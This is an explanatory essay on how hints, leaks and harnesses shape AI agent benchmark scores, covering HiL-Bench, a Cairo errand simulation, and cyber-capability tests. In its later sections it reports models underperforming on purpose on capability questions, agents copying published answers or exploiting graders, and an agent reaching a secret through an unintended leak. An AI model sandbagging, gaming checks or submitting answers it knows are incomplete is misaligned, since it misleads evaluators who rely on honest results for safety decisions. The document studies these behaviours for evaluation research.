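An agent can also fail to get information that a colleague would readily provide. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removes or obscures several pieces of essential information in each of 300 database and software tasks. One task asks the agent to count "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask for the definition through a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable person. In the hinted condition, it receives all the missing information at the start.

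The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts and the share of the missing items it obtained by asking.

| Model | Database: information supplied | Database: must ask | Items obtained | Software: information supplied | Software: must ask | Items obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
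| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

The models solved almost nothing without the tool, so the recovered share is roughly the "must ask" score divided by the score with the information supplied. This share ranges from 6% to 43% on the database tasks and from 2% to 14% on the software tasks. The hinted runs correctly show a knowledge gap, but they don't show why the gap remains when the agent can ask.

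A task is usually missing about four items, and the agent needs all of them, so it can ask several good questions and still fail. If Opus had an independent 61% chance of getting each item, it would get all four only 14% of the time.

The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked only one or two questions per task and usually went ahead on a wrong assumption. Opus asked almost five questions per software task, but only about a quarter of them were about missing information. It also sometimes submitted an answer after recognising that it couldn't complete the task.

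Trinh and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to judge when to ask, rather than to do the work. The hinted scores support this, but the size of the difference partly reflects the design. The benchmark includes only tasks that models rarely solved without the information and that at least one model usually solved with it. The tool is also less helpful than most colleagues would be, because it rejects broad questions and supplies at most one missing item per question. And an agent that learns something halfway through a task may have to undo earlier work, unlike one that had the information from the start.

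Training a model on the definition of a quick pit stop would help it with only one question. Trinh and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-32B to ask for missing information, rewarding questions that obtained it and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. The trained model asked better questions on new tasks and solved more of those tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so the model had learned something more general than the missing facts.

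Later models have improved on some of these tasks without any such experiment. GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the software tasks when it had to ask for the missing items, while GPT-5.4 solved 1%. GPT-5.5 also obtained 55% of those items, twice GPT-5.4's share.

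## What does a hinted score say about an agent's general capability?

A hinted score measures how well an agent works after someone else has done part of the task. If the hint supplies the hardest part, a high score shows that the agent can carry out a known solution, but not that it could have found one. A low score doesn't prove the agent incapable, since it may have run out of time, worked in an unsuitable harness or received a hint written for another model. Hinted scores are most informative when users will supply the same information in practice, or when evaluators want to know how close a model is to succeeding alone.

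### One lamp or nine

Ahmed and Khalil's paper *Memphis* (2026) describes a simulation of a real errand. In October 2026, they had GPT-6.1 Sol manage two human workers in Cairo by chat for five shifts. Sol had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to get as many USB desk lamps built from components as it could, and ended up with two. The simulation covers the first two shifts. A second copy of Sol plays the workers, the shops and the rest of the city. Everything the real workers saw, such as a shop's stock and prices, is the same in every trial, but other details vary between five versions of the city.

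The score is the number of working lamps delivered by the deadline. The hint is a page of notes "left by a previous project manager". The table gives the average number of lamps per trial, with 95% intervals.

| Agent | Without the hint | With the hint | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 (0.0 to 2.6) | 9.2 (7.4 to 11.2) | 8.2 (6.6 to 10.2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.2 (1.3 to 2.9) | 4.6 (2.0 to 7.2) | 2.4 (0.3 to 4.4) |

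Five versions of one city are a small sample, and Sol had only one trial per version in each condition. But chance can't explain its gain. Sol also attempted the task in two earlier builds of the simulator, and across the three builds it delivered more lamps with the hint in all 15 comparisons.

The notes contain much of what Sol had to find out in Cairo: which district sells the parts, which cable lets a 12-volt light run from a USB port, who will join the wires, and that phone holders make good stands. After two shifts of the original attempt, Sol had settled on a design but still had no lamp. A hinted agent starts roughly at that point, with two shifts left to use the design. The hinted score of 9.2 shows that Sol can coordinate two unreliable workers, a budget and a deadline once someone has worked out what to make and where to buy it, but only the unhinted score of 1.0 measures how well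 Sol does when it has to work that out too.

The gain comes from advice on procedure as well as from missing facts. The second half of the notes lists mistakes by earlier managers, including turning down good stands as too expensive, and advises comparing the price of a stand with the whole budget. In one unhinted trial, Sol turned down five folding stands and five clamp arms in the first fifteen minutes, then had the workers strap lights to water bottles, and delivered nothing that counted. Sol knew the prices and the budget, so this was a procedure gap, and the advice would have corrected it. Ahmed and Khalil attribute much of Sol's difficulty to not knowing where to buy parts and how to organise the work. Their experiment can't separate these two causes, because the notes contained both kinds of help and there was no control hint. Testing the facts and the warnings separately would be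 an easy next step.

The simulation also slightly favours the plan in the notes, because its electricians always finished the wiring on time and the real ones often didn't. Ahmed and Khalil estimate that realistic delays would reduce each hinted run's result by between almost nothing and 2.3 lamps, depending on how long the delays last, which would still leave most of the gain.

With partial credit, an agent can even get a high hinted score when its final answer is wrong. In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), an agent had to choose channels by their cost and exposure, using population figures that it derived from images. It scored 0.31 without a hint and 0.62 when it was given the correct figures. When it was instead told which standard optimisation problem to use, it scored 0.85, but its final answer was wrong because it applied the right method to its own incorrect figures.

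### Low scores with a hint

With the hint, Opus delivered half as many lamps as Sol, but its score of 4.6 may reflect how well the notes suit Opus as much as its ability to carry out a plan. Ahmed and Khalil revised the notes twice while testing them on Sol, and the last revision added advice about Sol's own mistakes, which differed from Opus's. Of Opus's 30 trials, 27 fell short of nine lamps, and in 22 of those the limit was the number of stands. Opus usually bought every tall stand in two or three districts and never sent a worker to the others. The notes include a warning that stands are scarce but no list of other places to look. The two models also ran in different harnesses.

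A hinted score also depends heavily on luck. In the first of three rounds, Opus delivered eight lamps with the hint and eight without, so an evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that the hint didn't help. In the second round, it delivered 30 with the hint and seven without. In one version of the city, its three hinted trials produced zero, 12 and 12 lamps. The zero came from a batch of 13 lamps that all used a light of unknown voltage.

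Agents can also score badly because they stop too soon. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) describes agents that had to keep working on security tasks after they tried to finish. Some got further, although the gains shrank as the runs went on and varied with the difficulty of the task. Agents tended to achieve less of a goal in runs where they declared it impossible. That could be because they gave up or because they were right about their chances, and we can't tell which from the correlation.

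Time limits have a similar effect. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on simulated company networks with a two-hour limit. GLM-5.1's runs lasted 111 minutes on average, so many probably ran out of time. A better hint might have helped it partly by saving time, and a longer limit might have helped it without any hint.

Some failures begin in the test environment. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used a language model to search the logs of three benchmarks for obstacles such as crashing browsers and missing files. Agents met at least one in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. They might have failed some of those tasks anyway, so obstacles may have caused a smaller share of the failures. Still, obstacles were common enough that evaluators should rule them out before blaming the agent. The harness alone can also produce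 a low hinted score, since Qwen3.6-Plus failed with the private documents in its harness but succeeded with the same rules in a conversation.

### When the hint comes with the job

If users will give an agent certain information anyway, the hinted score is the one that matters to them. A firm that puts its overhead rate in every prompt doesn't need an agent that can guess it. If a manager in Cairo leaves good notes for the next manager, the hinted score of 9.2 lamps is a better forecast than the unhinted 1.0, at least within the simulation. Ahmed and Khalil have no evidence yet that scores in Memphis predict results with real workers.

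The hint has to resemble what users will provide. Evaluators who write notes with the answer key open, and revise them after watching the agent fail, probably end up with better notes than most firms have. A firm could also update its notes after every mistake, but its first agent would work with the first draft. How the agent gets the information matters too, because an agent that is given the right documents in its prompt is a different product from one that has to search for them or ask a colleague.

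The same information can be realistic for one user and a giveaway for another. In Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, agents have to show that a known security flaw exists by producing an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program and not the repaired one. There are 1,507 tasks from 188 real software projects, and evaluators can choose how much the agent receives:

| Level | What the agent receives |
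|---|---|
| 0 | The source code of the vulnerable program |
| 1 | Also a short description of the flaw |
| 2 | Also a record of where the program crashed when the reference solution ran |
| 3 | Also the official repair and the repaired code |

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses level 1 as the most realistic setting, because a developer often has the code and a bug report but no working example. It treats levels 2 and 3 as leaks of the solution, which is reasonable for a developer. But Wang and colleagues designed level 3 to represent the period after a patch is public and before everyone has installed it. An attacker in that period can study the patch as well, so for them level 3 is the ordinary task without hints.

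Level 1, the benchmark's main setting, already includes a hint compared with level 0. "Unhinted" therefore has no fixed meaning, and a score with that label is hard to interpret unless the evaluators state what information they gave the agent.

A hinted score doesn't show that an agent will still succeed once the hints are removed. When AhaBench removed the hints from its puzzles, every model it tested lost most of the gain.

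### Hints in tests for dangerous capabilities

Evaluators also give hints in tests they hope the model will fail. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes dangerous-capability evaluations as tests of whether a system is approaching or has passed a threshold that makes severe harm possible. Because developers can't run these tests constantly, they set a safety buffer, measured in computing power or months, and choose test results that would indicate a model is that far from the threshold.

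A pass or fail score is a poor guide to how close a model is to succeeding alone, because a model that fails at the first step and one that fails at the last both score zero. The Google DeepMind paper recommends measuring gradual progress and cites Phuong and colleagues (2024), who divided agent tasks into milestones. Hints offer another measure. A model that succeeds once it has one missing detail is probably closer to succeeding alone than a model that still fails with nearly the whole solution.

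*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) combines the two ideas. Its 40 tasks come from professional hacking competitions, where the goal is to recover a secret string. An agent can attempt a task unguided or answer a series of questions that lead up to the secret. The questions don't include their own answers, but they show the agent what to look for, and a question can reveal the answer to the previous one. In an example from the paper, GPT-4o failed to name a vulnerable file, and the next question included the file's name. GPT-4o answered that question and the next two, the last of which asked for the secret.

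Zhang and colleagues would give this run two scores. The agent gets four-fifths for the questions it answered, and a full success for "subtask-guided performance", which counts only the last question. Because that question is the original task, they can compare the guided score directly with the unguided one. But each question has its own step limit, so evaluators need to check that guided agents don't get more steps in total.

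In 2024, unguided agents solved only tasks that the fastest human team had finished within 11 minutes. The hardest task took a human team almost 25 hours. Scores from that period are weak evidence about current models, but the design is still useful.

Liu and colleagues adapted CyberGym's levels to whole websites and company networks, with each level adding information. For websites, the first level gives agents only the address, the second adds a list of the vulnerable pages, and the third adds the type of flaw on each page. For networks, the first level gives an entry point, the second adds a map, and the third adds details of known weaknesses. Codex with GPT-5.5 did best. The table shows its average result per attempt with and without the more concrete hints, and the share of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts without them.

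| Tasks | Unhinted, average attempt | Unhinted, any of three attempts | Hinted, average attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 16.1% | 28.2% | 33.0% |
| Networks | 31.7% | 43.9% | 46.3% |

The hints doubled the success rate on websites, and finding the vulnerable pages seems to have been a large part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two steps from the home page and 11% of those six steps away. Giving an agent a list of pages removes that search, so success with the list is no evidence that the agent could have found the pages itself.

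Giving the unhinted agent two more attempts produced 72% of the gain from hints on websites and 84% on networks. This comparison favors the unhinted agent, since a hinted agent would also do better with three attempts. But an attacker who can try three times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, may not need the hint. Reporting that GPT-5.5 "needs help" to reach 46% on the networks would make it sound further from that level than it was.

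OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a simulated scenario in which a model must find and exploit a flaw in a modified program. Earlier models had solved it only when testers supplied certain memory addresses. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose system card dates from November 2025, had failed without them. GPT-5.3-Codex, which appeared in February 2026, solved it without the addresses.

The hinted successes would have been a good early warning, because they showed that the earlier models could do everything in the scenario except obtain one kind of information. However, OpenAI reported the hinted result together with the unaided success, so the hinted result wasn't a forecast that came true. It also covers only one scenario, and the card gives no hinted success rate.

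### Can a hinted failure support a claim of safety?

The argument for safety is that a model that fails even with help would surely fail without it. This is the earlier upper-bound argument applied to safety, and it needs the same conditions. The Othello task in RExBench is a counterexample, because step-by-step instructions made an agent fail at something it could do without them.

In safety tests, a model may also decline to do the task. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 of the trials on company networks, and Liu and colleagues left those trials out of its score. Counting them as failures would have confused unwillingness with inability. For its biology tests, OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. The same system card includes a finding by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed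 on questions about its capabilities. A hint can't correct for that, because a model that is deliberately underperforming can also ignore the hint.

Evaluators can at least deal with agents that give up. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge and restarted the agent whenever it stopped without a solution. The agent often stopped to ask for hints, against its instructions. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), from a joint exercise by several governments' AI safety institutes, includes log checks for abandoned tasks, faulty virtual machines and malformed tool calls. After checks like these, a failure with the hint is much better evidence about the agent's capability.

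Failing a benchmark can affect which safeguards a company applies to a model. OpenAI regards strong results on three security benchmarks as necessary but not sufficient for "High" capability, the level at which it requires extra safeguards. Earlier models fell short on at least one, and OpenAI concluded from this and other evidence that they were below that level. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability and applied the safeguards. Under this rule, a mistaken failure may leave a dangerous model without extra safeguards. Evaluators therefore have good reason to err towards too much help, even though a mistaken pass leads to unnecessary precautions.

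Even a genuine failure applies only to the tasks in the test. When Wang and colleagues asked agents to reproduce known flaws, some of the agents' inputs crashed the repaired or latest version of the program instead. Those attempts scored zero, yet they led to ten previously unknown vulnerabilities being discovered. The agents in Liu and colleagues' tests also found real flaws that weren't in the answer key. The reference solution is only one way to cause harm, so an agent that scores low at reproducing it might still cause harm in other ways.

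A hinted failure also goes out of date quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the length of security tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, two later models exceeded that trend. Even at the trend's pace, models would be able to complete tasks four times as long in a little over nine months. A safety case that relies on a model needing help should therefore include a date for the next test.

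If a model succeeds only with a hint, a safety claim depends on who could supply that hint. Public repairs and bug reports are available to nearly anyone, so evaluators should treat success with them as a capability the model already has. It is more reassuring if the model needs a hint that took an expert several days to write, but only until someone shares the hint. A hinted test also doesn't measure how much a model helps people. The Google DeepMind paper describes a separate kind of experiment for this, in which researchers measure how much better people do a difficult or dangerous task with the model's assistance.

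### Accidental hints

So far the evaluators have known when an agent had help, but an agent may also find the answer in its files, look it up online or remember it from training. Some "unhinted" runs are then effectively hinted, which shrinks the difference between the hinted and unhinted scores.

Suppose that an agent succeeds 30% of the time without any help and 60% with a hint, and that a leak as useful as the hint affects a fifth of the unhinted runs at random. The unhinted score becomes 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%, and the measured gain falls from 30 points to 24. In general, if a share λ of the unhinted runs benefit from the leak:

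measured gain = (1 − λ) × true gain

An evaluator who doesn't notice the leak would underestimate the knowledge gap and overestimate what the agent can do alone. The formula counts only runs in which the agent benefits from the leak. Engländer and colleagues showed that agents often ignore a solution that is available to them.

Documented leaks have come from the web and from prompts. In logs from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, agents found the official answer online instead of doing the task in eight cases among 21,730 runs, either on the dataset site Hugging Face or in a paper. A larger problem was in one of the harnesses for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, whose prompt included real test tasks as worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after they had paid for the runs, and they discarded the results.

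A leak can account for much of a high score. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 that captured 19 of 27 targets in a security exercise, but the logs later showed that it had retrieved published solutions. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite a less obvious leak in KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors. The benchmark left the correct results in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

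Evaluators should repeat a test after fixing a leak, because a success that used the leak doesn't show whether the model needed it. In two of OpenAI's scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex obtained a secret from a logging system that the designers hadn't meant it to reach. After OpenAI closed the leaks, the model found the intended solution in the first scenario, but in the second it kept looking for similar leaks and failed. OpenAI also notes that real attackers use such leaks, so a run that is invalid as a test of the intended skill may still be evidence of a dangerous one.

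Memorised answers are harder to detect because nothing appears in the log. Benchmark makers can reduce the risk by using recent or unpublished material. Nearly half of Cybench's tasks appeared after the training cutoff of every model in the study but one. Wang and colleagues included 139 newer vulnerabilities in CyberGym and found no strong effect of memorisation. Liu and colleagues used 110 website flaws, of which 18 were undisclosed and 36 were artificial. These protections weaken once a benchmark is published, because later models may have trained on it.

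The gain can also look too large. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes reference solutions that depend on something the instructions never reveal. In a task about cleaning up invoices, for example, the task writer may choose one way of matching misspelled names and forget that others are just as sensible. An agent without the solution then fails and an agent with it succeeds, even if both are equally skilled. Tian, Li and colleagues built such tasks deliberately to test for missing information. When a task leaves out information by accident, evaluators may mistake the poor specification for a weakness of the agent.

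Bercovich checks whether the reference solution investigates the problem before fixing it, because a solution that goes straight to the fix may rely on the author's private knowledge. To find leaks, Bercovich suggests telling the agent to cheat and seeing on which tasks it succeeds. An audit of five public benchmarks found that agents could cheat on more than 15% of the tasks. Many of those exploits attacked the grader and needed no knowledge of the answer, but they raise the unhinted score just as leaks do.

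### What a report should state

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and found shortcomings in how all of them reported results. Reports of hinted tests need more detail than most, because readers have to judge the hint as well as the agent. The right-hand column shows what a reader can learn about each item from Memphis, which reports most of them unusually well.

| What to report | In Memphis |
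|---|---|
| The full text of the hint, and where the agent saw it | One page, printed in full and added to the end of the task |
| Who wrote it, and how | The researchers, who revised it twice while testing it on Sol |
| Both scores, with their uncertainty | 1.0 and 9.2 lamps for Sol, 2.2 and 4.6 for Opus, with intervals |
| Trials per task in each condition | One for Sol in the final round, three for Opus |
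| Model settings, harness and budgets | Medium reasoning effort for both models, different harnesses, 7,000 pounds |
| Control hints | None |
| Possible leaks and faults in the test | An audit of every trial, and a list of known errors in the simulator |
| Results for each task, including those the hint made worse | Every trial listed separately |

The hint's full text matters because a short label can mislead readers. "Where to buy parts and who can wire them" is a fair summary of the Memphis hint, but it leaves out the list of past mistakes, so someone who read only the summary would probably attribute the whole gain to missing facts. In security tests, where publishing the full hint may be dangerous, evaluators can instead describe what kind of information it contained and how long an expert needed to write it, and show the text to an outside reviewer.

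Readers can compare models better if they know how the hint was developed. If evaluators revise a hint until one model succeeds, they should test the final hint on new tasks, or at least on a model that played no part in the revisions. Ahmed and Khalil tested theirs on such a model, Opus, and could therefore see that the hint might favour Sol. They used the same five versions of the city throughout, so Sol's 9.2 may also be partly due to revisions that happened to suit those versions.

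Results for each task can show harm that the average hides. Opus gained 2.4 lamps from the hint on average, but all of that gain came from three versions of the city. In a fourth, it delivered eight lamps over three trials with the hint and eight without it. In the fifth, it delivered two without the hint and none with it.
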